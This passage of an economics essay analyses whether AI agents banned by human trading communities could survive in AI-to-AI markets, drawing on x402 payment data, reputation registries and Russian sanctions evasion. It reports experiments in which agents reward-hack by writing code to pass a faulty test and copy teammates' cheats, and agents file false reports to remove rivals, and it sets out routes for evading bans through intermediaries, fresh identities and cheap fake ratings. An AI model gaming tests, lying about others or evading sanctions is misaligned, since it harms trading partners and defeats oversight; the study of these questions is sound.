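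Rapid growth in the number of payments does not necessarily improve a seller's chances of finding work. In Kranton's model, people leave personal trade for the market because more participants make it easier to find a trading partner. On x402, the number of active payers fell from about 175,000 in October 2025 to under 15,000 in January 2026, while the average number of payments per payer rose from 23 to 832. A seller looking for work gains nothing when a small number of wallets pay their own operators more often.

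Later figures from Chainalysis are more encouraging for sellers. In late 2025, the median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment was 73 days. By the third quarter of 2026 it was 18 minutes. The share of active wallets that received another deposit within 30 days rose from about 71 per cent to about 90 per cent over a year. Grigera Naón takes this as a sign that developers have moved from experiments to regular use. But an operator paying itself would also spend its deposits quickly, so faster spending is only weak evidence of new customers.

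Public blockchain data also leaves out much of what agents buy. Visa distinguishes small payments between programs from purchases an agent makes for a person, such as a flight or a subscription, which mostly go through cards. The second kind could be far larger, but the sellers are usually ordinary businesses, so it does little to help an agent that those businesses have banned. The Machine Payments Protocol, a rival to x402 from the payments companies Stripe and Tempo, handled about 115,000 payments totaling $25,000 in its first few weeks in early 2026, according to Visa.

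### Emergent and permeable

If the market grows, its effect on bans will depend partly on how it is connected to the human economy. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues distinguish intentional agent economies, which are designed for a purpose such as safe testing, from emergent ones, which arise as people adopt the technology. Either kind can be permeable to the human economy or largely sealed off from it. An emergent, fully permeable agent economy would amount to AI agents taking part in the existing human economy.

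Tomašev and colleagues expect a large, permeable economy of AI agents by default because nobody has to decide to create one. Companies are already deploying agents for many kinds of work, and common standards now let agents from different developers communicate. Keeping their trade separate from the human economy would take deliberate effort by many parties. They describe permeability as a collective property that results from everyone's choices and that no single actor controls. A company that closed its agents off from human customers would lose business while other companies' agents carried on as before.

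The argument is persuasive about permeability but less informative about size. x402 fits the description fairly well, since its designers built a payment method and left others to decide what to trade. It is also highly permeable, because developers pay in dollar tokens and sellers receive the same tokens. Although the market was easy to enter, confirmed trade was still very small after more than a year.

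Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a less permeable economy might use its own currency to keep a crash among fast-trading agents from spreading to human markets. Such a currency could also affect bans. If an agent could exchange its earnings only for computing time, its principal would have less to gain from sending a banned agent to work there, but the agent could use those earnings to keep running even if no human would deal with it. Tomašev and colleagues think people might be able to exchange such currencies for ordinary money under regulation, in which case a principal could still take out the profits.

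Economists have few established results about trade between AI agents. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) treat as open questions how these agents will interact with humans and each other, how they will affect markets and firms, and what institutions they will need. Models of community enforcement by exclusion assume that traders respond to the loss of future income, but AI agents may not. The models also assume that the trader who cheats loses the income, which is seldom true of an agent working for someone else.

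### Agents trading in experiments

Experimenters can study how agents trade with each other because they know which agents are buying and which are selling. Microsoft researchers built a simulated marketplace, *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), in which AI assistants shopped on behalf of customers and other agents sold on behalf of competing businesses. The main set-up had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The customers' agents had to search for suitable businesses, ask them questions, compare their offers and pay.

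The best models came close to the best possible deals when the search tool showed them the right businesses, but did much worse when they had more options to sort through. All the models tended to accept the first offer they received, so answering quickly was 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as offering better quality. If real agents also took the first offer instead of comparing sellers carefully, a banned agent that answered quickly might find customers without having to persuade anyone to overlook its record.

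In *Project Deal* (2026), a smaller experiment with real goods, Anthropic had its Claude agents buy and sell belongings for 69 of its employees, each with a $100 budget. The agents negotiated with each other without consulting the employees and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. When Anthropic gave some people a stronger model and others a weaker one, the stronger model got better terms, but the people with the weaker one did not notice they were worse off. Tomašev and colleagues cite other early work in which more capable assistants also negotiated better deals.

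These experiments leave little doubt that AI agents can negotiate and complete trades with each other. They provide less evidence about bans, because each market was closed and temporary. The employees were colleagues who could complain in person about a bad deal, and the simulated businesses had no future income to protect. Experimenters could address this by giving AI agents a second market and varying how much they can earn there, which the laboratory studies of expulsion did not do.

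### Who loses when an agent is banned

An AI agent usually has no income of its own to lose. A developer puts stablecoins into its wallet, the agent spends them on the developer's behalf, and the developer tops the wallet up when it runs low. Amazon Web Services now lets customers set a budget and a time limit for their agents' payments, according to EconoTimes. If other traders ban an agent, the developer loses the income the agent would have brought in.

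In the condition for honesty, v is therefore what the principal earns through the agent, and u is the most the principal could earn by using the agent elsewhere or replacing it. A company that can switch off a banned agent and start another loses very little, even if no AI agent would deal with the banned one.

Banning a cheating agent's principal, rather than only the agent, can deter cheating even when the principal could replace most of its income in other markets. Suppose a company runs 20 agents that each earn 1 per period, its discount factor is 0.9, and one agent could gain 30 by cheating. If others ban only that agent, the company loses at most 9, so cheating pays. If they ban the company and all its agents, it loses 180, or 36 if other markets could replace 80 per cent of its income. Either loss is more than the 30 gained, so the ban would deter cheating.

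It can be hard to tell whom to ban, however. Visa points out that if an agent buys the wrong thing, or if someone tricks it into misusing its budget, the fault might lie with the user, the platform that runs the agent, the developer of the model or the merchant. Legal responsibility is still unsettled. If only the developer could have prevented the mistake, banning the user will not stop it from happening again. But the user may switch to another developer's agent, and the original developer would then eventually lose business too.

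Payment records do not identify the principal either. Public registers let people declare that they own an agent's wallet, but Hodge notes that most owners do not and that nobody verifies the claims. One operator can also use many wallets. The operator lnpay used 337, and banning one of them would have disrupted at most a few tens of dollars of its starting capital.

### Do any agents support themselves?

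An agent that paid for its own computing power out of its own earnings could not fall back on an owner's other business if human customers banned it. It would have to find other customers to survive, so trade with AI agents might matter more to it than to a company's agent. But the threat of a ban would influence its behavior only if its designers or its training had led it to value staying in business.

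Tomašev and colleagues describe arrangements close to this. In one of their examples, a robot's agent agrees to do a task for another agent and charges for its time and the energy it uses. In another, a personal assistant gives up a holiday booking that a second assistant wants more, and spends the payment on later requests. The robot's earnings could cover some of its running costs, but the personal assistant is acting for its user, who benefits from whatever it earns.

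Neither Hodge nor Ling and colleagues identify an agent that supports itself on x402, meaning one whose wallet receives money from unrelated customers and spends it on services such as inference. Such spending would create chains of payments from one seller to the next, but Ling and colleagues found almost none. The lnpay wallets spent $1.26 million that they had received through x402, but only $314 of that came from outside their group.

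A self-supporting agent could still go unnoticed if it received money in one wallet and spent it from another, with an ordinary transfer in between. A wallet that covered its own costs also would not prove that the agent owned the money, because a person might hold the keys and be free to empty it at any time. Human customers who banned the agent would then be taking income from that person, whether or not they knew who it was.

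## Would AI agents deal with one that humans have banned?

Even a large AI-to-AI economy could be a poor outside option for an agent that humans have banned. The other agents might refuse to deal with it, or they might fail to keep each other honest and cheat so often that trading with them earns very little.

### What an AI buyer would make of a ban

An AI buyer has good reason to treat a human ban as a warning. Greif's merchants refused to deal with cheats without assuming that they would cheat again, but that assumption is more plausible for AI agents, because an agent that runs on the same model with the same instructions will probably act much as it did before. However, its operator could replace the model overnight, and the old record would then be a poor guide to the new agent. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should include its operator, software version,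 permitted tasks and past behaviour, as well as a name or wallet address. A buyer could then check whether a banned agent still runs the software it used when it cheated.

Most AI buyers also act for people or companies that must obey the law and want to keep their customers. A company whose agent buys data from a known fraudster may end up with stolen data, so it might well tell its agent to avoid banned sellers, even when they are cheaper.

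But an AI buyer might accept the banned agent. The victims were humans, and Greif's two-coalition argument suggests that one group will often ignore offences against another. The buyer may not have heard of the ban, or may suspect that a competitor invented the complaint. The banned agent can also cut its price.

Suppose an AI buyer wants data worth 20 cents to it. Honest sellers charge 10 cents in advance and deliver 95 per cent of the time, so the buyer gains 9 cents on average. If it expects a banned seller to deliver only 80 per cent of the time, it gains just as much at a price of 7 cents. A discount of 30 per cent would therefore make up for the bad record.

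That discount reduces the banned agent's income. In the ten-partner example from the first section, the ban failed once outside income exceeded about 6.67. If AI customers replaced eight of the ten partners but paid 30 per cent less, the agent would earn 5.6 and the ban would still deter it. If they expected it to deliver 90 per cent of the time, they would need a discount of only 10 per cent, so the agent would earn 7.2 and the ban would fail. AI buyers can therefore make a human ban effective while still dealing with the banned agent, if they distrust it enough to pay much less.

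### A preference for machine-written text

If AI buyers favoured other AI systems, a banned agent might find customers despite its record. The best-known evidence for such a preference is *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito and colleagues, 2024). Five language models wrote their own versions of human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 research papers and 250 films. Each model then chose between a human's description and a model's, seeing each pair in both orders. Human judges preferred GPT-4's product descriptions to the human ones 36 per cent of the time, while the models preferred GPT-4's 77 to 95 per cent of the time.

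Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used the same data to test whether each model favoured its own writing. On average, a model chose its own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than the models' general tastes would predict, a difference that could easily be chance. The test would probably have detected a difference of 3.4 points or more. The models seem to like machine-written text regardless of which model wrote it.

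Models may favour their own text more strongly in hiring. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) studied models that screen job applications. Its abstract, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), reports a bias of 68 to 88 per cent towards résumés the models had generated themselves.

None of this is much evidence about whether AI agents would trade with a known cheat. The models in Laurito and colleagues' study compared descriptions of goods and had no information about the seller's conduct, so a dishonest human who used AI to write his description would have had the same advantage. The preference for AI-written text also doesn't help a banned agent compete with other AI agents, which write the same kind of prose. At most, it might help the agent win customers from honest human sellers. A better test would give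 AI buyers two equally well-written offers, one of them from a seller with a record of fraud, and vary whether the seller and its victims were human.

### What an AI buyer can look up

AI buyers can refuse a banned agent only if they can find out about the ban. The most ambitious public system for checking unfamiliar agents is *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), a blockchain standard. It has been running on Ethereum since January 2026 and was later added to other blockchains. An Identity Registry gives each agent a number and links to a file describing its services. Customers post scores in a Reputation Registry. The standard also provides for a Validation Registry, where third parties would record checks of an agent's work, but nobody had deployed one by May 2026.

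Anyone can register an agent, and De Rossi and colleagues wanted each agent's identifier to be "censorship-resistant", so no official could remove a cheat from the registry. A human community could post a ban there only as negative feedback, which other traders could heed or ignore.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied the registries on three blockchains up to May 2026. They found about 173,000 registered agents, but only 3 to 15 per cent, depending on the blockchain, had a valid file that listed a service. The original proposal let customers leave feedback only if the seller had authorised it when accepting the job. In the system that Xiong and colleagues studied, anyone except an agent's owner and operators can rate it without ever having dealt with it.

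The Reputation Registry also has no fixed scale and no official score. A buyer chooses which reviewers to include and gets the average of their ratings. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, a single new rating of

(n + 1)τ − nm

moves the average to any chosen value, τ. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce that to zero. Xiong and colleagues put the typical cost of making or destroying a reputation at about 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains.

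Many people seem to have taken advantage of this. Xiong and colleagues flagged between 59 and 91 per cent of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as belonging to groups of accounts that acted together. Without those reviewers, no valid feedback would remain for 16 per cent of rated agents on Ethereum and 87 per cent on Base, which carries most of the payments described in the previous section. *AgentValve* (2026) cites measurements in which more than 98 per cent of feedback records had neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task.

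If a human community posted a warning in this registry about a cheat, an AI buyer could not easily tell it from a competitor's attack, and the cheat could bury the warning under easily produced praise. Buyers that relied on the registry would therefore probably accept many banned agents without knowing it. But they would also have little reason to trust any agent with a large sum, so a banned agent might find only small jobs.

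### Hiding a ban and living with one

A banned agent can limit its losses in two ways. It can reset its identity and return to the customers who banned it, who will no longer recognise it. Or it can serve other customers (its outside option), who may know about the ban but do not mind.

A trader can defeat a ban by returning under a new name, even if no other market exists. Suppose the trader with ten partners could gain 30 by cheating one of them and then return this way. If he would start with one partner in the next period and gain another each period after that, he would lose 31.4 in present value before he had ten again, so he stays honest. If he would gain two partners per period, he would lose only 16.3, so he cheats.

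The two escapes are more powerful together. If AI customers filled just one of his vacant places while he slowly rebuilt his business, his loss would fall from 31.4 to 25.9, and cheating would become profitable. So an AI market far too small to defeat a ban by itself could still defeat one by supporting an agent while it established a new name.

A cheat could also avoid the slow start of a new identity by buying one that already has good ratings. Each ERC-8004 identity is a token that its owner can transfer, and the ratings stay attached to it. A community that identifies the principals behind agents can stop its members from dealing with a cheat under a new name, but it can't stop AI buyers outside the community from knowingly accepting banned agents. Even if those buyers were persuaded to respect bans, they could still deal with a banned agent they failed to recognise.

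### When a good name is worth cashing in

If a community cannot trace new names to their owners, it has to rely on agents valuing the names they already have. Gatta and colleagues model reputation as capital that an agent builds by working honestly and can cash in by cheating. An agent's business depends on how good its ratings are and how much evidence supports them, so five stars from three customers attract less work than five stars from thousands.

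The main trade-off is easiest to see when records change so slowly that an honest agent's business stays at its present level, B. In each period, the agent can work honestly for a fee, f, on each unit of business, or steal a share, θ. Stealing also costs it a fixed amount, K, to get going again under a new name, after which its business is only B₀. If it then works honestly, stealing pays when

θB − K + δfB₀/(1−δ) > fB/(1−δ).

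The right-hand side is the value of staying honest from now on. In their numerical examples, Gatta and colleagues set θ at 0.7, f at 0.06, K at 0.05 and B₀ at 0.01, with 1 as the largest possible amount of business. With δ = 0.9, future fees are worth 0.6B, less than the 0.7B that the agent could steal. The temptation grows with the agent's business, and stealing pays once B exceeds about 0.45, so customers would be safer with a minor agent than with a well-known one. With δ = 0.95, the fees are worth 1.2B and the agent stays honest at any size.

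The agent may also keep its old name after cheating and accept lower ratings. Gatta and colleagues find that cheating is then generally profitable in more situations than if the agent has to start over, because its long history still brings in business. By the same logic, AI buyers who treated a human ban as one bad review among thousands of good ones would do little to deter cheating.

Now suppose that a banned agent restarts in an AI market, where B₀ is the business it can find. With δ = 0.95, an agent with the maximum business of 1 would cheat its human customers if it could then work honestly in the AI market with at least 48 per cent as much business. If it could also cheat there in every period, restarting at the same level each time, 11 per cent would be enough.

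The 11 per cent figure, which might make a market full of easy victims look like the better refuge, assumes that AI customers keep trusting new agents however many of them cheat. In the version of Greif's model where merchants ignored records, they foresaw the cheating and hired agents only for work worth a high wage. AI buyers might take longer to learn, and a serial cheat could do well among them until they did.

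AI markets could protect buyers by requiring a deposit that an agent loses if it cheats. Suppose the deposit is a share s of the agent's business B, and tying up that money costs a fraction a of the deposit each period. The deposit lowers the gain from cheating by sB, but it also lowers the value of future honest work by asB/(1−δ). In the numerical example, with δ = 0.9 and a = 0.03, a deposit of 10 per cent would keep even the largest agent honest.

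Deposits work less well if the money has valuable other uses. Once *a* exceeds 1−δ, a larger deposit can increase the temptation to cheat for an agent with a lot of business. Gatta and colleagues show that, in this simple case, a larger deposit never makes cheating worthwhile for an agent that would otherwise have been honest, as long as honest work remains profitable. But deposits can lower the quality of honest agents' work, because they make additional business less profitable and agents then put less effort into earning the ratings that would attract it.

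A buyer who can claim a large enough deposit if the seller cheats has little reason to care about the seller's past, including whether humans have banned it. Deposits could therefore let an AI market accept banned agents and still keep cheating under control.

### Can AI agents remove their own cheats?

Without deposits, AI agents would have to identify cheats and exclude them. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested whether they could do this in three simulated settings: agents competing to market products on social media, rival chatbots competing for users, and fishing firms sharing a lake. Half the agents in each setting were "bad". Some had been trained on material such as harmful medical advice or insecure code, and others had been told to win at all costs. Each simulation lasted 15 rounds, and the researchers repeated each setting eight times.

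Agents could report one another for breaking the rules. Under the simplest system, a single report removed an agent, which then earned nothing for the rest of the simulation. Bad agents used this to get rid of competitors. In the marketing and chatbot settings, those with the harmful training filed so many false reports that good agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones, although the training hadn't involved reporting. In the fishing setting, their reports were mostly accurate, because a competitor who overfished also harmed them. When Ye and Steinhardt instead told the bad agents to win at all costs, false reports removed most of the fishing firms within three rounds.

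Ye and Steinhardt then tried four ways of making reports more reliable. The table shows how well each distinguished bad agents from good ones when the bad agents had the harmful training. A score of 1 means the method did no better than removing agents at random.

| Response to a report | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the agent at once | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Have a small AI model check the report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
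| Check it, and remove the reporter if it is false | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Check it, and give less weight to reporters who have been wrong | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| The same, with a growing penalty for each false report | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Removing false reporters did worse than chance in the chatbot setting because it punished good agents for honest mistakes. The system with growing penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 tested combinations of setting and bad agent. An agent starts with a reliability of 0.67 under this system. After five accurate and five false reports, its reliability falls to 0.13 if the penalty factor is 3, compared with 0.54 if accurate and false reports count equally. Agents therefore can't offset habitual lying by filing some honest reports.

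These results suggest that AI markets could exclude many of their own cheats, but only with some care. They don't show whether the threat of exclusion would make agents behave better, and the removed agents had no other market to join. The results also give AI buyers reasons both to honor human bans and to be wary of them. Harmful training in one area led agents to misbehave in others, so an agent that cheated humans may well cheat AI agents too. But a market that excluded agents over any human complaint would encourage their competitors to invent complaints.

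### Cheating that spreads

AI agents may learn cheating from each other, which would be another reason to keep known cheats out. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents solved programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code failed. An agent could report the fault or, against its instructions, cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test.

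In the first experiment, 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of each member's earlier work. When agents saw that a teammate's cheat had passed as acceptable work, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

Catching the cheats did not end the cheating. An AI reviewer that examined the code approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record still went on to cheat.

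Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. In each network, one agent cheated in every round, and each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the others. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent in three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12 per cent.

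Unlike the players in Kandori's contagion model, Vaid's agents copied cheats that had not harmed them, so the spread of cheating did not deter anyone. If a market admitted a known cheat, some of its honest members might therefore start cheating too, and expelling the original cheat later might not reverse this.

The effects of exposure did not always last. On the second problem in the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. In another experiment, 70 per cent of agents who had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those who started with an empty record. But when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39 per cent cheated. Replacing an agent may therefore remove much of a bad influence, in which case a ban on the old agent would be weaker evidence about how its replacement will behave.

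How agents respond to cheating also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it had seen a cheat accepted. A market of such agents might be able to admit a known cheater without much risk of imitation. However, the cheating in Vaid's experiments was on a test, and no agent defrauded a trading partner or risked future income. We can't tell from these experiments how quickly fraud would spread among agents that trade for money.

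### A refuge has to hold together

An economic model of village insurance explains why it matters whether AI agents can keep each other honest. In many poor villages, people with a good harvest help those with a bad one and expect the same in return. Someone with a good harvest may be tempted to keep it all and leave the arrangement. Earlier models assumed that they would leave alone. *Group Formation in Risk-Sharing Arrangements* (Genicot and Ray, 2003) also lets several people leave together and insure one another.

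They treat a breakaway group as a threat only if its own members would keep their promises. If g is the gain from refusing to help this year, a villager with a good harvest will help when

g ≤ [δ/(1−δ)](Vₙ − Vₛ),

where Vₙ is a member's well-being per period in the full group and Vₛ is the same person's well-being in the breakaway group. This is the usual condition for honesty, with the breakaway group as the outside option. A group that would soon fall apart does not count, because its members would end up on their own.

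A larger group can break down as smaller groups within it become more stable. Genicot and Ray give an example with three villagers whose harvests become steadily riskier. At first, only the full group is stable. Then a pair becomes stable too, but it provides too little insurance to tempt anyone away. At a higher level of risk, the pair becomes attractive enough that the group of three breaks down, although the three would have been better insured together. At a still higher level, the group of three becomes stable again.

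In an example with ten villagers, the full group could achieve 85 per cent of the possible gain from insurance if people could leave only individually. If they can also leave in groups, no group larger than three is stable, and the average gain falls to 34 per cent.

If banned AI agents went on cheating one another, their group would offer them little, and the threat of a ban would still deter agents in good standing. An AI market that can punish its own cheats is a greater threat to human bans. Suppose such a market could replace eight of a banned agent's ten partners. If fraud by other agents took more than a sixth of what the banned agent earned there, the market would be worth less to it than 6.67 partners, and the human ban would work again. Better enforcement among AI agents would reduce those losses and could defeat the ban, even if no more agents joined the market.

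The comparison is not exact, because in Genicot and Ray's model only members of an existing group can break away together. A banned agent could instead join AI agents that had never belonged to the human community. It would not have to persuade anyone else to leave, and honest agents might already be keeping order in the market. This makes the AI market a more serious threat than a breakaway group of cheats.

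### Good order and human bans

At present, human bans probably work more because trade between AI agents is disorderly than because the agents refuse to deal with cheats. The public registry is full of unreliable ratings, and, as the previous section showed, few payments between independent parties have been confirmed. If developers made identities harder to abandon and tied ratings to real purchases, AI agents could trade larger sums with less risk. Trading with other agents would then be a better fallback for an agent that humans had banned, unless those agents also refused to deal with it.

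The same improvements would make human bans easier for AI buyers to find and check. Whether buyers acted on a ban would depend partly on what they expected other buyers to do. Like Greif's merchants, they would have reason to avoid a banned agent if they expected most others to avoid it too. But if they expected others to ignore human bans and punish only offences against AI agents, a banned agent would have as much to lose in the AI market as any other member, and buyers could trust it almost as readily. So two equally orderly AI markets could have opposite effects on a human ban, and an agreement between communities to recognise each other's bans might determine which happened.

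## What would a banned AI agent still need from humans?

An agent that humans have banned may find AI customers, but it still needs a computer to run on and a way to receive money. Its outside option is what it earns from those customers minus its costs. People and human-owned companies still supply most of what an agent needs, so a ban could work by raising those costs, even if every AI customer ignored the ban.

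### What an agent has to buy

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks who buys AI chips, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Even leading AI developers depend on such companies, and cloud partners own virtually all the computing capacity of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

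This concentration gives humans limited control over a single agent. The agent needs only a tiny fraction of the 29 per cent that belongs to others, so all five companies could refuse to serve it with little effect unless the smaller owners refused too. An intermediary could also rent a server from one of the five on the agent's behalf, and the company would see an ordinary customer running ordinary software.

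An agent also needs an AI model. If it uses a closed model, the developer or cloud company that runs the model can close its account. Developers of open-weight models publish the model itself, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and nobody can take it back. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A banned agent could switch to a slightly worse open-weight model or query a closed one through somebody else's account.

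Humans have even less leverage over a banned agent through hosting and electricity. Many companies rent out servers, and an agent that queries a model hosted elsewhere can run on a cheap one. The local electricity supplier may be a monopoly, but it sells to the data centre and does not know which programs run there, so it could more easily cut off the whole building than one agent.

Of the things a banned agent would need, money comes from the fewest suppliers. Circle, which issues the USDC token, says USDC accounts for 98.8 per cent of agents' payments by value, according to Daodu's *AI Agents Are Starting to Pay for Things in Crypto* (2026). Hodge's figure for the x402 payment system was about the same. Circle can freeze an agent's USDC whether the agent holds it directly, which doesn't require an account at Circle, or through an intermediary.

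States run the courts, and an AI agent cannot sue in its own name, so its principal or a company the principal founded for the purpose would have to sue. Nobody would go to court over a job worth a few cents, so this matters mainly for larger jobs, where one side has to trust the other. It also matters when an agent buys through an intermediary, because if the intermediary keeps the money and delivers nothing, the principal can sue only by revealing the arrangement.

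A banned agent could therefore get all of these inputs through somebody else, though using the courts this way would be difficult. The harm a ban does to the agent depends on how much this help costs.

### How expensive evasion must be

The trader in the running example earns 10 per period in good standing and could gain 30 by cheating. A ban deters him if his outside option, u, is at most 6.67. Suppose the trader is an AI agent that could earn 12 per period from AI customers after a ban, but needs computing power that costs 4. Then u is 8 and the ban fails. If sellers of computing power refuse to deal with the agent, and it has to buy through intermediaries who charge 50 per cent more, it pays 6 and keeps 6, so the ban deters it. A markup of about 33 per cent would be just enough to deter it.

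A ban therefore does not have to be airtight, as long as evading it is costly enough. If an agent earns R from AI customers and would normally spend C on its inputs, the ban deters it once the markup reaches

(R − C − 6.67)/C.

Agents that spend little on inputs are hard to hurt in this way. One that earned 9 and spent 1 would also have an outside option of 8, but intermediaries would have to charge it 133 per cent extra for the ban to work. If it earned 20 and spent 12, an extra 11 per cent would be enough. The required markup also rises with the temptation to cheat. If the agent in the first example could gain 80 instead of 30, the threshold for u would be 1.11 and the markup would have to reach 172 per cent.

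A banned agent that buys computing power through an intermediary may end up paying more than the quoted price. If the intermediary charges 20 per cent more than normal but disappears with the money one time in eight, each unit of computing power that arrives costs the agent 37 per cent more than normal, so the ban still punishes the agent.

Shortages can have the same effect as high prices. If intermediaries charged the normal price but could supply only 80 per cent of the computing power, and the agent's earnings fell in proportion, u would be 6.4. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because the agent would drop its least profitable customers first.

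### Trade that went around the sanctions

A banned agent could look for other suppliers, as Russia could under sanctions. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western countries banned exports that had made up 36 per cent of Russia's imports by value, but most emerging economies did not join the ban.

*Trade sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) used customs records to compare sanctioned and unsanctioned goods before and after Russia invaded Ukraine. Russia's imports of sanctioned goods from the countries that had banned them fell by 55 per cent. Russia made up part of the loss through third countries, but its total imports of these goods were still down by 27 per cent through 2023. Firms that had relied on these imports lost 14 per cent of their output, and their competitors did not fill the gap. In the example, if earnings fell in proportion, a 27 per cent shortage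 of computing power would reduce u to about 5.8, even at normal prices.

Other researchers disagree about how much got through. Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025), in *Working Around Sanctions*, looked separately at an official list of the goods that matter most to Russia's weapons industry, such as processors and bearings. For 73 per cent of these products, countries that had not imposed sanctions fully replaced what Russia had lost, and the total value of its imports rose. But Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, found that the value of imports of goods on the same list fell by more than half for an extended period.

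The results may differ partly because Emlinger and Lefebvre relied in part on Russian customs declarations, while Risinger and Hilgenstock used exports reported by Russia's suppliers, who have reason to hide such sales. Simola (2026), in *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia*, compares both kinds of record for five of the listed goods, and both show less trade in 2024 than in 2021. A substantial fall therefore seems more likely than a rise, but trade clearly continued.

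Researchers agree more closely that Russia paid extra. To estimate how much, Emlinger and Lefebvre compared the prices that Russia and other countries paid for the same product from the same place. Korhonen and Simola did something similar for China and Turkey in *From Sanctions to Price Surges* (2025). Chinese prices for export-controlled goods rose by 87 per cent for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, but by 9 per cent for buyers elsewhere, according to The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2026). The increase relevant to the cost of evasion is about 72 per cent, after removing the inflation that all buyers faced.

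The table applies these and other estimates to the cost of computing power in the example. The ban works if u is at most 6.67.

| What Russia bought | Source | Extra cost | u at that markup |
|---|---|---|---|
| All imports | Emlinger and Lefebvre | 13 per cent | 7.5 |
| Imports from countries without sanctions | Emlinger and Lefebvre | 22 per cent | 7.1 |
| Sanctioned goods from China | Simola | 40–60 per cent | 5.6–6.4 |
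| Export-controlled goods from China | The Moscow Times | 72 per cent | 5.1 |
| Goods critical to weapons | Emlinger and Lefebvre | 122 per cent | 3.1 |
| The same goods from China, in 2025 | Risinger and Hilgenstock | about 300 per cent | 0 (the agent shuts down) |

The average markup on all imports would be too low for the ban to work, but the markups on goods that the West tried hardest to keep from Russia would be more than enough. The last figure probably overstates the effect of sanctions, because it compares what Russia paid China with what China's other customers paid, and Russia was already paying more in 2021. Compared with world prices, Russia's premium on these goods was below 50 per cent for most of the war. Risinger and Hilgenstock also warn that such estimates depend heavily on method. For example, an average price per item can rise because buyers switch to better versions.

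Price comparisons can understate the cost of sanctions. Simola cites survey evidence that substitutes from China and other countries that had not imposed sanctions were often of lower quality. Similarly, a banned agent that had to use an older model or slower chips would lose customers even if it paid no visible markup.

### Why intermediaries can charge more

Emlinger and Lefebvre attribute most of the rise in Russia's import prices to suppliers widening their profit margins. Transport and insurance became about 3 per cent more expensive, but suppliers' prices before freight rose by 9 per cent. With Western competitors gone, the remaining suppliers could charge more. Rerouting Western goods through other countries did not explain the overall increase.

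The markup should therefore depend on how many sellers are willing to deal with the banned party. Risinger and Hilgenstock's figures fit this reasonably well. Russia used to buy most of its computer-controlled machine tools from Western countries. It now has almost no alternative to Chinese ones and pays about four times what other customers pay for them. Suppliers outside China charged Russia hardly any premium for electronic components that more countries make.

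Computing power could be more like the electronic components. An intermediary can rent a server and pass on access within minutes, without freight or customs checks. If many people offered this service, competition could push the markup well below 33 per cent. But a cloud company can shut off a server whenever it discovers who is using it, whereas a toolmaker cannot take back a machine from a Russian factory. Epoch AI also finds that demand for AI models' output seems to be growing much faster than supply. Resellers who can easily find other customers have little reason to take a risk for a banned one unless it pays extra.

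Russia had much more trouble replacing lenders than suppliers. Most of its foreign loans and investment had come from countries that imposed sanctions, and Simola finds that other countries did not take their place. By the end of 2024, the Russian government's foreign debt was 70 per cent lower than three years earlier. The war itself would have deterred many lenders, so sanctions do not explain the whole decline. Still, a seller paid on delivery risks much less than a lender. A banned agent may likewise find it easier to pay in advance for computing power than to borrow or hold other people's money.

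Sanctions have also failed to end the war, as Simola acknowledges. A punishment can hurt someone and still not deter them if they stand to gain enough. Russia's case is therefore better evidence of how much evasion costs than of whether that cost will change behaviour.

### How an issuer freezes money

A stablecoin is a program on a blockchain that records how many tokens each address holds. The programs behind the main dollar stablecoins also let the issuer keep a list of blocked addresses. A blocked address's tokens remain visible on the blockchain, but the program rejects any payment from that address, and the issuer can refuse to exchange the tokens for dollars. If an agent held USDC at a blocked address, its signed x402 authorisations would no longer move any money.

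Authorities used this power against Garantex, a cryptocurrency exchange they accused of laundering money. In March 2025 the United States, Germany and Finland seized its website and froze over $26 million of its cryptocurrency, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). CoinGeek reports that Tether, which issues the dollar stablecoin USDT, froze $28 million in wallets Garantex controlled. The two figures probably refer to much the same money.

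The exchange's officers quickly set up a new exchange, Grinex, and moved their customers there. The US Treasury alleges that Grinex then used a rouble stablecoin called A7A5 to let those customers recover their frozen funds, according to Finance Magnates' *US Sanctions Russia's Crypto Exchange, Executives Over $100 Million in Illicit Transactions*. If so, the freeze took money from the exchange without keeping its customers away.

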